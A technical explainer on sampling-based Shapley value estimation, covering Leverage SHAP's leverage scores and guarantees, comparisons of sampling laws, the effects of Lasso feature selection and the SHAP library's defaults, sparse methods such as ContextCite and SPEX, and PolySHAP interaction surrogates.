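Suppose we fit the line y = βx to four points with x = 1, 1, 1 and 3. Least squares gives β = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + 3y₄)/12, where 12 is the sum of the squared x values. If y₄ rises by 1, β rises by 0.25 and the fitted value at x = 3 rises by 0.75. If y₁ rises by 1, the fitted value at x = 1 rises by only 1/12. These two numbers, 0.75 and 1/12, are the leverage scores of the two points. In general, for a matrix X whose rows are the data points, the leverage score of a row x is

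ℓ = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ

The scores depend on the x values alone, and they add up to the number of coefficients, here one.

Now suppose each y takes so long to observe that we can draw only a few points. For the sampled sums to be correct on average, each drawn point needs a weight of one over its probability. With uniform draws, a point with x = 1 contributes 4 × 1 = 4 to the sampled sum of squares and the point with x = 3 contributes 4 × 9 = 36, so the sum varies from run to run. If the probabilities equal the leverage scores, every draw contributes 12, because 1/(1/12) = 9/(9/12) = 12. With several coefficients, the sum of squares becomes a matrix. Sampling by leverage still gives every row a contribution of the same size, though in different directions, and this keeps the sampled matrix close to the true one with relatively few rows.

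### The leverage score of a coalition

The Shapley regression has 2ⁿ − 2 rows, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones, so computing the leverage scores from their definition would take as long as computing the exact answer. Musco and Witter found a faster method, which begins by removing the efficiency constraint.

Any explanation that satisfies the constraint consists of an equal share for every player plus deviations that sum to zero. The method subtracts s/n from every entry of a mask and the members' equal shares from the coalition's value, fits the deviations without a constraint, and then adds the equal share back to each. In the four-player game with Shapley values (4, 2, 0, 0), the mask of {1} becomes (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and its value becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Fitting over all coalitions gives the deviations (2.5, 0.5, −1.5, −1.5), and adding 1.5 to each gives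 the Shapley values. Subtracting s/n from the masks is the same as multiplying them by the projection P = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

After this projection, the kernel-weighted matrix XᵀX is simply (n − 1)/n times P, so the regression is equally informative in every direction that the constraint leaves open. The leverage score of a coalition is then its kernel weight times the squared length of its centred mask, s(n − s)/n, times a constant:

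ℓ(S) = [ n / (n − 1) ] × w(s) × s(n − s)/n = 1 / C(n, s)

The factor s(n − s) in the length cancels the same factor in the kernel's denominator. With four players, each coalition of size 1 or 3 has a leverage score of 1/4, and each coalition of size 2 has a score of 1/6. The scores for each size therefore sum to 1, and the total over all three sizes is 3, which is the number of unknowns the constraint leaves.

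A sampler can thus draw a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then pick a coalition of that size at random. The table below compares the shares of the draws for ten players. The last column gives the weight of one leverage draw in the regression, relative to a draw of size 5.

| Size | Uniform draws | Kernel draws | Leverage draws | Weight of a leverage draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 19.6% | 11.1% | 2.78 |
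| 2 | 4.4% | 11.0% | 11.1% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 11.7% | 8.4% | 11.1% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 20.5% | 7.4% | 11.1% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 24.7% | 7.1% | 11.1% | 1.00 |

Whether leverage or kernel draws work better depends on where the additive surrogate fits badly, which Kish's formula ignores. By that formula, leverage draws are slightly less efficient than kernel draws, since 1,000 of them are equivalent to about 845 equally weighted ones. The two distributions also differ more as players are added. With 100 players, 19.5% of kernel draws are coalitions of size 1 or 99, compared with 2% of leverage draws.

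### The algorithm step by step

Leverage SHAP combines these scores with pairing and with sampling without replacement, so that no coalition enters twice. For ten players and a budget of 100 it works like this:

1. Evaluate the empty and the full coalition, which leaves 98 evaluations.
2. Find the quota per size that uses up the 98. Sizes 1 and 9 have only ten coalitions each, so all 20 enter. The other 78 evaluations spread over seven sizes, which gives a quota of 11.1 each.
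3. Include each complementary pair with a probability equal to the quota divided by the number of coalitions of that size, or 1 if the quota covers them all. The probability is 25% at size 2 and 4.4% at size 5. To avoid going through every pair, the algorithm draws the number of pairs for each size from a binomial distribution and then picks that many different ones.
4. Evaluate the included coalitions and weight each one by its kernel weight divided by its inclusion probability. A coalition of size 1 gets 0.1 and one of size 5 gets 0.032.
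5. Fit the deviations by weighted least squares and add the equal share to each player.

A sampler that draws with replacement can pick one coalition five times and miss another, so even 2ⁿ draws don't guarantee the exact answer. Step 3 never repeats a coalition, so its weights contain no random counts, much like Olsen and Jullum's corrected weights. Once the budget reaches 2ⁿ, every coalition is sampled with probability 1 and the result is exact.

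The number of evaluations in step 3 varies around the budget. Musco and Witter's released code avoids this by replacing the binomial draws with their expected values, rounded to meet an even budget exactly. The number of coalitions of each size is then the same in every run, as in stratified sampling. Their proof does not cover this fixed-count version. Neither version was consistently better in their tests, which fits Aanes's finding that fixed counts add little to a paired regression.

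### What the guarantee bounds

The theorem concerns the loss, meaning the kernel-weighted sum of squared gaps between the surrogate and v over all 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions, including those the sampler never evaluates. The true Shapley values φ have the smallest loss of any explanation that satisfies the constraint. Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate φ̃ comes close to it:

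loss(φ̃) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(φ)

The expected number of evaluations this takes is at most a constant times

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

The n log(n/δ) evaluations keep the sampled matrix close to the true one in every direction. The other n/(εδ) average out the surrogate's misfit.

A small loss matters to a user only if it implies accurate attributions. Here it does, because the projected regression is equally sensitive in every direction. The squared distance from the Shapley values is a fixed multiple of the excess loss:

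|φ̃ − φ|² = [ n / (n − 1) ] × [ loss(φ̃) − loss(φ) ]

In the four-player game, the Shapley values have a loss of 6. The unstable explanation (2, 0, 0, 4) from the section on the SHAP library has a loss of 24. The formula gives a squared distance of 4/3 × 18 = 24, which matches 2² + 2² + 0² + 4². Combining the formula with the theorem gives the bound on the attributions:

|φ̃ − φ|² ≤ ε γ |φ|²

The factor γ is the regression loss at the Shapley values divided by the part of v that the surrogate explains, after the equal shares are removed. It is 0 for a game without joint effects and 0.73 for the four-player game. Computing γ requires evaluating every coalition, so users cannot compute it for a large model. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, Musco and Witter found median values between 0.14 and 0.40. They also built artificial games with chosen values of γ, and the errors of KernelSHAP,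 the SHAP library and Leverage SHAP increased with γ.

The theorem is more useful for showing how the required number of evaluations grows than for choosing a budget. For 30 players and a 10% chance of failure, the constants in the proof would require about 14,000 evaluations for the logarithmic part alone, almost seven times the SHAP library's default. The experiments show good accuracy with far fewer evaluations.

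Musco and Witter show that guaranteeing each Shapley value to within a constant factor is NP-hard, so a bound on the total error is the realistic goal. Their example is a function v that is 0 for every coalition except one. The Shapley values are not all zero, but a sampler that misses this coalition returns zeros.

### Experiments and the ablation

Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets from the SHAP library with 4 to 101 features. They trained XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth four so that an exact algorithm for trees could compute the true Shapley values. Budgets ran from 5n to 160n evaluations, with 100 runs each. They measured error as the squared distance from the true values divided by the squared length of the vector of true values.

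Leverage SHAP had half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, averaged over all settings where the budget did not cover every coalition. Its error was about a quarter of the library's on the three datasets with 8 to 12 features, and about 65% of the library's on the four with 60 or more.

They also ran versions that lack one ingredient each. The table gives the mean error at a budget of 10n, in thousandths, for five of the datasets:

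| Method | California (8) | Adult (12) | Independent (60) | NHANES (79) | Communities (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel draws, unpaired, with replacement | 30.0 | 59.6 | 26.9 | 54.2 | 118 |
| Kernel draws, paired, with replacement | 0.69 | 6.35 | 4.25 | 7.72 | 25.7 |
| SHAP library's KernelSHAP | 3.01 | 10.4 | 5.07 | 7.13 | 23.1 |
| SHAP library's PermutationSHAP | 1.31 | 13.2 | 5.29 | 5.69 | 29.1 |
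| Leverage draws, unpaired, without replacement | 12.4 | 42.5 | 16.1 | 33.2 | 67.2 |
| Leverage draws, paired, with replacement | 0.60 | 4.74 | 2.63 | 4.65 | 13.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.25 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 13.9 |

Pairing has the largest effect on the error of Leverage SHAP, which is about five times as large without it on the Communities data and 50 times as large on the California data. With pairing and sampling with replacement in both cases, switching from kernel to leverage draws lowers the error by 12% on the California data and by 47% on the Communities data. Sampling without replacement more than halves the error with eight features and makes no clear difference with 60 or more, where a sampler rarely draws the same coalition twice.

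On the small datasets, the SHAP library did worse than plain paired kernel draws, probably because it doesn't pair coalitions of exactly half the features with their complements. With eight features, about a sixth of its random draws have that size. Leverage SHAP does pair these coalitions, so part of its large gain on small problems comes from a flaw in the baseline and not from leverage scores.

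The theorem bounds the loss, which differs little between methods in practice. With 10n or more evaluations, every paired method came within a few percent of the smallest possible loss, but the methods' attribution errors differed by a factor of two or more.

Musco and Witter also tested Leverage SHAP with random noise added to every v(S), as happens when a tool estimates each value from a new small sample of background rows. When the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1, Leverage SHAP had the lowest median error on every dataset where the budget did not cover all coalitions. At 0.5 and 1, its error was close to the SHAP library's, and the library's was sometimes lower.

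### A bound for KernelSHAP itself

In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025), Chen, Seshadri and colleagues at JPMorganChase later proved a finite-budget bound that also applies to kernel draws. They start from the same projection, whose solution has two equivalent forms. One is a regression, which KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP solve on a sample. The other is a weighted average of coalition values, which Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP estimates from a sample.

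For the regression, the distance between estimate and Shapley values stays below ε, now in the units of the model's output, with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of draws is a sufficiently large multiple of

V/(δε²) + η log(n/δ)

Both V and η depend on the ratio between a coalition's leverage score and its probability of being drawn. η is the largest such ratio. It equals n − 1 for leverage draws and grows like n log n for kernel draws. With 100 players, it is 99 for leverage draws and about 259 for kernel draws. V is the sum of the surrogate's squared misfit over all coalitions, with each term multiplied by the coalition's kernel weight and ratio. The bound for the weighted average has only the first term, with the values of v in place of the misfit. This is consistent with the extra noise that Covert and Lee found in the unbiased version.

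Chen and colleagues compare leverage draws and kernel draws with a compromise they call modified ℓ₂ sampling. It takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities and rescales. For ten players it puts 15.1% of the draws on size 1 and 9.0% on size 5. The comparison of V comes out as follows:

- Kernel draws can be worse than leverage draws by a factor of about log n at most, and better by a factor of up to about n/log n.
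- Modified draws are never worse than leverage draws by more than a constant factor, and can be better by a factor of up to about √n.

Their experiments, all with pairing, used tree models on eight tabular datasets and gave a different ranking, with leverage draws slightly better than modified draws and clearly better than kernel draws. Sampling with replacement beat sampling without it on some datasets, though it makes no sense for budgets above 2ⁿ.

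Chen and colleagues also reworked the sampler for image models with 784 and 3,072 inputs, where the binomial coefficients overflow a computer's number format. They suggest a practical check that doesn't require the unknown quantities in the bound. Because the error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of draws, a user can run the tool once with many draws and treat the result as the truth when judging a run with far fewer.

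The bound does not cover the SHAP library's pairing of coalitions or its rescaled counts, because the proofs assume coalitions that are drawn independently or included by separate coin flips.

### Why no sampling law is best for every game

A method with a smaller upper bound on its error does not necessarily have a smaller error. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, work out the error itself. They show that for many Shapley estimators it equals an average of independent terms, one per draw, plus a remainder. The average contributes V/m to the mean squared error after m draws, and for the sampled regression this V is the same quantity as in the bound above.

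Their corollary on KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP concerns the remainder and does not compare the leading variance of the two methods. It implies that, if V grows in proportion to n, V/m is a good approximation once the budget is well above n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. For 30 players, the logarithmic factors are about 134 and 12. These budgets are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary, so the difference between them does not show that KernelSHAP is less accurate.

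The formula for V does allow a direct comparison. Let R(s) be the average squared misfit of the exact additive surrogate over the coalitions of size s, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). Inserting the two sampling laws gives

kernel draws: V = 2H × the sum of R(s) over all sizes

leverage draws: V = n(n − 1) × the sum of R(s) / (s(n − s)) over all sizes

Kernel draws weight the misfit equally at every coalition size, while leverage draws give it less weight at the middle sizes. If the misfit R(s) is the same at every size, the two weightings give exactly the same result. Random noise adds the same amount to the misfit at every size, so the advantage of leverage draws should shrink as noise increases, which explains the noise experiment.

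In models, the misfit tends to be larger in the middle. For a joint effect of two players, R(s) is proportional to s(n − s), because that is how often a coalition of size s contains exactly one of the two. The four-player game has such an effect, and V is 24.4 for kernel draws and 24 for leverage draws. With ten players and the same effect, it is 83 and 72. Pairing removes two-player effects altogether, but the part of a three-player effect that survives pairing is also proportional to s(n − s). For a game with one three-player effect, paired leverage draws therefore have 3(n − 1)/((n + 1)H) times the variance of paired kernel draws. This ratio agrees surprisingly well with the errors that Musco and Witter measured for the two versions with replacement:

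| Dataset | Features | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The tree models contain many overlapping effects, so some of the agreement is due to chance. A ratio of 0.6 means that the typical distance between two runs shrinks by about 23%. Paired kernel draws could give the same improvement with a budget two thirds larger.

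A simple game reverses the ranking. Let v be 1 for every coalition of exactly one player and 0 for all others. The Shapley values are all zero, so the only misfit is at size 1. With 100 players, V is 100 for leverage draws and 10.4 for kernel draws. Chen and colleagues built a similar synthetic example, with the misfit at very small and very large coalitions. Kernel and modified draws clearly beat leverage draws on it.

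The SHAP library would handle this game perfectly, since with 100 features and the default budget it evaluates every coalition of sizes 1 and 99. Leverage SHAP evaluates them all only when its quota reaches 100 per size, at a budget of about 9,900. This difference may also matter for real models. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Chen and colleagues found that the SHAP library ranked the pixels very accurately. They suggest this may be because it evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions early.

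For any given game, the best law that depends only on coalition size gives size s a share of the draws proportional to

√( R(s) / (s(n − s)) )

The best of the three sampling laws depends on how the misfit varies with coalition size s, so none is best for every game. Leverage draws are best if the misfit is proportional to s(n − s), modified draws if it is the same at every size, and kernel draws if it is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)). Leverage draws are a reasonable default for tree models on tabular data, where the evidence for them is strongest.

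A tool can also estimate the misfit before it draws most of its coalitions. EASE, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses 20% of the budget for a pilot sample that estimates how badly a surrogate fits at each coalition size. It then draws the remaining coalitions based on those estimates, much like two-stage allocation in stratified sampling. On six real problems, including a classifier of small images and three tabular models, EASE had the lowest error over most of the budget range. The gains were clear on the images but small on the tabular models, where an additive surrogate already captures most of the variation. EASE also fits its surrogate differently and corrects it with an average of the residuals, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from the way it samples coalitions.

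## Lasso: selecting features before or during the regression

The methods so far change which coalitions enter the regression and their weights, but the surrogate keeps a coefficient for every player. The Lasso is a linear regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. Explanation tools use it to shorten the list of features a reader has to check, and sometimes to get an estimate from fewer coalitions than there are players.

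### What the penalty does

The Lasso minimises the same weighted sum of squared gaps as least squares, plus a charge for the coefficients:

sum of weight × [v(S) − g(S)]² + λ × (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|)

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients. A player keeps a non-zero coefficient only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. This penalty grows at the same rate from zero onward, so weak players get coefficients of exactly zero. A penalty on the squares would be almost flat near zero, so it would shrink the coefficients without making them zero.

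In the four-player game, v is 2 if player 1 is present, plus 4 if players 1 and 2 are both present. If all 16 coalitions enter the fit with equal weight, the presence of one player is uncorrelated with the presence of any other. The Lasso then shrinks each of the least-squares coefficients, (4, 2, 0, 0), toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. A penalty that shrinks them by 1 gives (3, 1, 0, 0), and one that shrinks them by 3 gives (1, 0, 0, 0).

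A tool can report these coefficients as the explanation, or it can use the Lasso only to choose the players and then refit the regression on those players by least squares. SHAP's documentation calls its own procedure a "debiased lasso", because the refit undoes the shrinkage. In the example, the smaller penalty keeps players 1 and 2, and a refit under the efficiency constraint returns (4, 2, 0, 0). The larger penalty keeps only player 1, so the refit assigns it the whole total and returns (6, 0, 0, 0).

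Lasso coefficients used directly as attributions break efficiency, since (3, 1, 0, 0) adds up to 4 and the total is 6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes the values of the empty and full coalitions as hard constraints in KernelSHAP, and a plain Lasso has neither constraint. Linearity also fails. If we split the game into one worth 2 when player 1 is present and one worth 4 when players 1 and 2 are both present, the smaller penalty gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). These add up to (2, 1, 0, 0), but the Lasso on the whole game gives (3, 1, 0, 0). Interchangeable players still get equal shares and players without effect still get zero, at least when the fit includes all coalitions.

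Selection with a constrained refit preserves efficiency but can break the other three properties. Linearity fails because which players are selected depends on the game. Symmetry fails when only one of two equal players is selected, and a player with no effect can receive credit if it is selected while contributing players are not.

### The options in the SHAP library

The SHAP library's KernelSHAP has an argument called l1_reg that controls the selection step. It accepts these settings:

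- "aic" or "bic" picks the penalty with an information criterion, a score that adds up the misfit and a charge for each non-zero coefficient. The charge is 2 for AIC and the logarithm of the number of rows for BIC, or about 7.6 with 2,000 rows. In an ordinary regression with random noise, a feature without effect would pass AIC's test about 16% of the time and BIC's about 0.6%, so AIC tends to keep more features.
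- A number sets the penalty directly. The right number depends on the units of the model's output. A penalty that suits probabilities between 0 and 1 does next to nothing for a model that predicts house prices in dollars.
- "num_features(10)", or the same with another number, keeps that many features.
- "auto", which SHAP has deprecated, applies AIC if the library has evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions and otherwise selects nothing.

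Until version 0.47.0, the default was "auto". With 13 features, the default budget of 2,074 covers 25% of the 8,190 coalitions, so the library fitted every feature. With 14 features, the budget of 2,076 covers only 13% of the 16,382 coalitions, so the library used AIC to select features.

Since version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the default keeps ten features regardless of how many coalitions the library has evaluated. This first matters with 11 features, where the library could still return the exact Shapley values. The new default instead drops one feature and refits the other ten, which gives the same answer on every run but not the exact one.

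The change was originally planned for version 0.29, according to an old SHAP warning reproduced in a tutorial from Contextual AI, an explanation toolkit. It arrived in version 0.47.0, but the release notes did not list it. Other implementations still use the old default, "auto", including RAPIDS's version for graphics processors and, according to Seldon's documentation, Alibi, a library that builds on SHAP's code. Two people who run "KernelSHAP with default settings" on the same model may therefore get 30 non-zero attributions, ten, or however many AIC keeps.

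### Ten features out of thirty

With 30 features, the default budget of 2,108 coalitions is far more than a least-squares fit needs to determine all 30 attributions, so the reason to select features by default must be readability. Kelodjou and colleagues give this reason for the option, as do many who cite research on how much information people can take in.

The distance formula from the section on Leverage SHAP shows where the share of the other 20 features goes. If every coalition is in the fit, the refit returns whichever explanation is closest to the Shapley values among those that give the dropped features zero and add up to the right total. That explanation adds the same amount to each kept feature:

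refitted value = Shapley value + (sum of the dropped Shapley values) / (number of kept features)

Suppose ten features have a Shapley value of 0.5 each and another twenty have 0.1 each. The total is 7, and the twenty small features account for 2 of it. If Lasso keeps only the ten large features, the refit divides that 2 equally among them, so each gets 0.5 + 2/10 = 0.7. This is 40% too high, and the output doesn't show that the other features mattered. The refit adds the same amount to every kept feature regardless of its value, so one with a true value of −0.1 would come out at +0.1. If the dropped values are partly positive and partly negative, they may nearly cancel, and the refit then changes little. With a sample of coalitions, the shift is only approximately equal across features.

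To produce a short list without this distortion, a tool can fit all 30 features, show the ten largest attributions and add one line for the sum of the rest. In Alibi, setting l1_reg to 0 or False turns off feature selection. In the SHAP library, a user can set the number of features to 30 to keep them all.

### Steadier zeros, shakier borderline features

Selection also changes the variance, and it does so in opposite directions for different features. Suppose the estimates are normally distributed around the true values with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the tool keeps a feature only if its estimate is larger than 0.5 in absolute size. We can leave out the shift from the constraint for now. The reported values then behave as follows:

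| True value | Runs that keep the feature | Average reported value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.21 |

A feature without effect almost always gets exactly zero, and the standard deviation of its estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.06. A feature with a true value of 0.5 is dropped in half the runs. Selection keeps only estimates above 0.5, so the reported values jump between zero and around 0.66. Selection makes a feature's estimate steadier only if its true value is below about 0.27.

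Whether selection reduces the total error depends on how many features are near the cutoff. Selection lowers the mean squared error for a zero feature from 0.04 to 0.004, but raises it for a feature at 0.5 from 0.04 to 0.145. Across twenty clear zeros, it reduces the total error by 0.72, about as much as it adds across seven borderline features.

A larger budget hardly helps the borderline features. Four times as many coalitions would halve the standard deviation of the estimates to 0.10, but the feature at 0.5 would still vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.29. Even with an enormous budget, it would switch between 0 and 0.5, giving a standard deviation of 0.25.

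The SHAP library's default keeps ten features, chosen by rank rather than by a fixed threshold, so the borderline features are those ranked near tenth. Which of them is kept also affects the values of the other selected features. If the tenth feature is worth +0.3 and the eleventh −0.3, swapping them changes the total value of the dropped features by 0.6, and the constraint moves each of the nine remaining features by 0.06. The default also keeps ten features when fewer matter. If only five of 30 matter, the other five places go to whichever features look largest by chance. Two runs would then have about six features in common, out of about 14 selected in at least one run, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, even if they agree perfectly on the five that matter.

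### Rerunning a Lasso selection

The clearest measurements of this effect are for LIME, the older method that fits a linear model to perturbed inputs. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) studied its usual procedure, which selects k features with the Lasso and then refits them by least squares. LIME's coefficients are not Shapley values, because it weights perturbed inputs by how close they are to the original and has no efficiency constraint, but it uses the same kind of selection step.

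In one experiment, a single prediction of a random forest on breast cancer data with 30 features was explained 100 times. Each run used 1,000 perturbed inputs and kept five features. Only three features appeared in every run.

Zhou and colleagues trace the instability to the way a program computes the Lasso. The program starts with all coefficients at zero and first adds the feature that correlates most strongly with v. It increases that feature's coefficient until another feature correlates equally strongly with what remains unexplained, then adds that one and repeats the process. If two candidates are almost tied, the random sample determines which one is added, and this affects all later steps.

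A test function with five input features and known answers shows this. At the chosen point, the second and third most important features have almost the same weight, as do the fourth and fifth. The sets of the top one, three and five features were identical across 20 runs. The average overlap fell to 0.82 for the top two and 0.79 for the top four, where the cutoff falls between two nearly equal features.

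Their remedy is to test, each time a feature enters, whether its lead over the runner-up would hold up in a new sample. If it would not, the algorithm draws more perturbed inputs and starts again. The number of inputs required grows with the square of the ratio of the wanted test statistic to the observed one. If a lead is significant only at the 20% level with 1,000 inputs, reaching the 5% level takes about 3,800. Two features with equal effects would keep the algorithm running forever, so the researchers set a maximum of 10,000 inputs. At that limit, the top four features on the cancer data were the same in all 20 runs, but fifth place still varied between two features with similar effects.

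The gains were largest for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features. For two patients, ordinary LIME's overlap was between 0.17 and 0.37, and the new version's was between 0.78 and 1. But the new version could use up to 100,000 perturbed inputs, compared with LIME's 1,000, and these experiments do not separate the benefit of the test from that of the larger sample.

### Fewer coalitions than players

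Selection is easier to justify when there are too few evaluations to determine every coefficient. A least-squares fit with 1,000 players needs at least 999 coalitions. If only three of the players matter, there are about 166 million possible sets of three, and 28 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify the right one. The Lasso comes close to this, needing a number of coalitions proportional to k log N when k of the N players have an effect.

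Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved such a bound in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* for cases where the players are training examples. Here v(S) is the behaviour of a model trained only on the examples in S, so each evaluation requires training a model. For each coalition, their method draws a probability p and includes each example with that probability. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all coalition sizes are equally likely, and a player's average marginal contribution is its Shapley value.

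Because the players share the same p, their presence is correlated: a high p includes most of them at once. To remove this correlation, the method encodes a present player as 1/p and an absent one as −1/(1 − p), up to a common factor. These values become very large when p is near 0 or 1, so Lin and colleagues keep p between ε and 1 − ε. The estimate then converges to a value slightly different from the Shapley value, and a smaller ε reduces this bias but slows convergence. The rescaled Lasso coefficients are the final explanation, so efficiency does not hold.

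The experiments compare the direct Lasso estimate with KernelSHAP, run with and without the SHAP library's Lasso filter. One test used an artificial game with 1,000 players that is worth 1 if at least two of three particular players are present. The other used 1,000 handwritten digits, ten of which the researchers had poisoned so that a small white square would make the model predict a zero. In both tests, the direct Lasso estimate reached a low error with the fewest coalitions.

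On the digits, KernelSHAP with the filter did equally well at small budgets but fell behind as the sample grew. The researchers think the filter missed one of the ten poisoned examples, and the refit can't restore a player that selection has removed. Plain KernelSHAP was slightly more accurate than the direct Lasso, but only with more than 50,000 coalitions. The digits experiment was run only once, so it gives little evidence of how much each method's results vary.

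Sparsity was a good assumption in these tests because a few poisoned examples caused the behaviour, but it held less well for ordinary predictions. On ImageNet photographs, the stricter of two standard ways to set the penalty selected few or no images, so Lin and colleagues switched to the looser one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the Lasso did not finish within an hour for four of 39 predictions, possibly because no sparse solution existed.

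Text in a language model's context seems to fit the sparsity assumption better. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains a model's response by treating each sentence of the context as a player. It removes random sentences, measures the probability that the model gives the same response, and fits a Lasso to the logit of that probability, since a logit can take any value. In one example with 98 sentences, two accounted for most of the response, and 32 evaluations were enough for a surrogate that predicted the effect of new removals well. Least squares would need at least 99 evaluations to determine the 98 weights and the intercept.

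Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared the two regressions on a summarisation task and a question-answering task, measuring the error on removals not used in the fit. The Lasso needed far fewer evaluations to give an accurate surrogate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens, the word fragments a model processes, with a fixed penalty of 0.01.

ContextCite draws every subset of sentences with equal probability, so even before the penalty shrinks them, its scores estimate Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values. A sentence's Banzhaf value is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other sentences. In the game worth 6 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, each of them has a Banzhaf value of 1.5 and a Shapley value of 2.

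### Sparse joint effects

A model may depend on many players and still have a simple structure, if only a few groups of players act together. *SPEX* (2025) looks for such groups using the Fourier transform of v. The transform writes v as a sum with one term for each group T of players. Each term is a coefficient F(T), multiplied by +1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's members and by −1 if it contains an odd number. In the four-player game, only four of the 16 coefficients are nonzero: 2 for the empty group, −2 for {1}, −1 for {2} and 1 for {1, 2}.

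The Shapley values follow from these coefficients without any further evaluations:

φᵢ = −2 × the sum of F(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members

For player 1 this gives −2 × (−2) = 4, and for player 2 it gives 2. The pair {1, 2} contributes nothing because it has an even number of members. The same cancellation makes paired sampling exact for pairwise effects.

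The transform also handles noise well. If each v(S) in a four-player game has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a Fourier coefficient averages all 16 values, so its error has standard deviation σ/4. The more intuitive coefficients measure what a group adds only when all its members are present. They sum the values with alternating signs without averaging, so the error for the coefficient of all four players has standard deviation 4σ. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up on language models, describes SPEX as the first robust method for joint effects to reach about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for an earlier framework.

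Few studies directly compare least squares and the Lasso across repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues reran a Lasso selection for LIME but did not rerun the same fit without it. Lin and colleagues compared both methods for Shapley values, with six random seeds on the artificial game, but they studied error rather than agreement between runs. GraphSVX, a method for graph networks covered later, has its own Lasso test. None of the tests on SHAP or LIME described here measures how much the library's ten-feature default changes the agreement between reruns of KernelSHAP on ordinary tabular data. Users can measure this for their own model by explaining one prediction several times with the default and several times with selection turned off.

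## Regressions with interaction terms, and control variates

The Lasso removes terms from the surrogate. A tool can instead add interaction terms so that the surrogate fits the value function v more closely. With fixed background data, results vary between reruns only because the surrogate does not fit v exactly, so a closer fit reduces that variation.

In the four-player game, v is 2 if player 1 is present, plus 4 if players 1 and 2 are both present, and the Shapley values are (4, 2, 0, 0). Suppose a sampler draws {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}, whose values are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The additive surrogate's coefficients must sum to 6, so the regression spreads the missing 4 equally and returns (3, 1, 1, 1). If the surrogate also has a term for players 1 and 2 both being present, the same four coalitions set the individual coefficients to 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the efficiency constraint assigns the remaining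 4 to the pair. Splitting that 4 equally between players 1 and 2 gives (4, 2, 0, 0). Any other sample that determines the five coefficients gives the same result.

*ShaplEIG* (2026), a paper on choosing coalitions adaptively, names two requirements for a richer surrogate. Its Shapley values must be easy to compute, and the estimate must reach the true values once the tool has evaluated every coalition. Many flexible models, such as ensembles of decision trees, don't automatically meet the second requirement, because they can misfit v even when trained on its value for every coalition.

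### PolySHAP

PolySHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, meets both requirements with a polynomial. The user chooses a set of groups of two or more players, called the interaction frontier, and each group T gets its own coefficient. With v(none) subtracted from all values, the surrogate is

g(S) = the sum of φᵢ over the players i in S + the sum of φ_T over the groups T that lie entirely inside S

The fit minimises the kernel-weighted squared gaps between g and v, under the constraint that all coefficients together add up to v(all players). A final step divides each group's coefficient equally among its members:

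Shapley value of i = φᵢ + the sum of φ_T / |T| over the groups T that contain i

When the fit includes all coalitions, PolySHAP returns the exact Shapley values for any choice of groups, even useless ones. KernelSHAP's exact fit finds the additive function closest to v in kernel-weighted distance. PolySHAP first finds the closest function in a larger family, and its conversion step then finds the additive function closest to that one. Both methods reach the same additive function, just as dropping a perpendicular from a point to the floor, and then another to a line on the floor, ends where a perpendicular dropped directly to the line would.

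Each interaction term adds a column to the regression. With 30 players, including every pair brings the total to 465 coefficients, adding every triple raises it to 4,525, and adding every group of four raises it to 31,930. The fit needs about as many evaluations as coefficients, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore also tested partial frontiers, for example all pairs and half of the triples.

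### Why pairing makes the pairwise terms redundant

As noted in the section on paired sampling, PolySHAP proves that adding all pairwise terms to a paired fit does not change its Shapley estimates. The cancellation shown in that section explains why. After subtracting each complement, the column for the pair of players i and j is exactly the average of their two individual columns, so it is redundant in the fit. The conversion step then gives half of the pair's coefficient to each player, which is what each would receive if that average replaced the pair column.

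However, the explicit pairwise fit needs many more evaluations. Each complementary pair gives one equation for the part of the fit that contains the 435 pairwise coefficients, so 30 players require at least 870 evaluations, compared with 58 for paired KernelSHAP.
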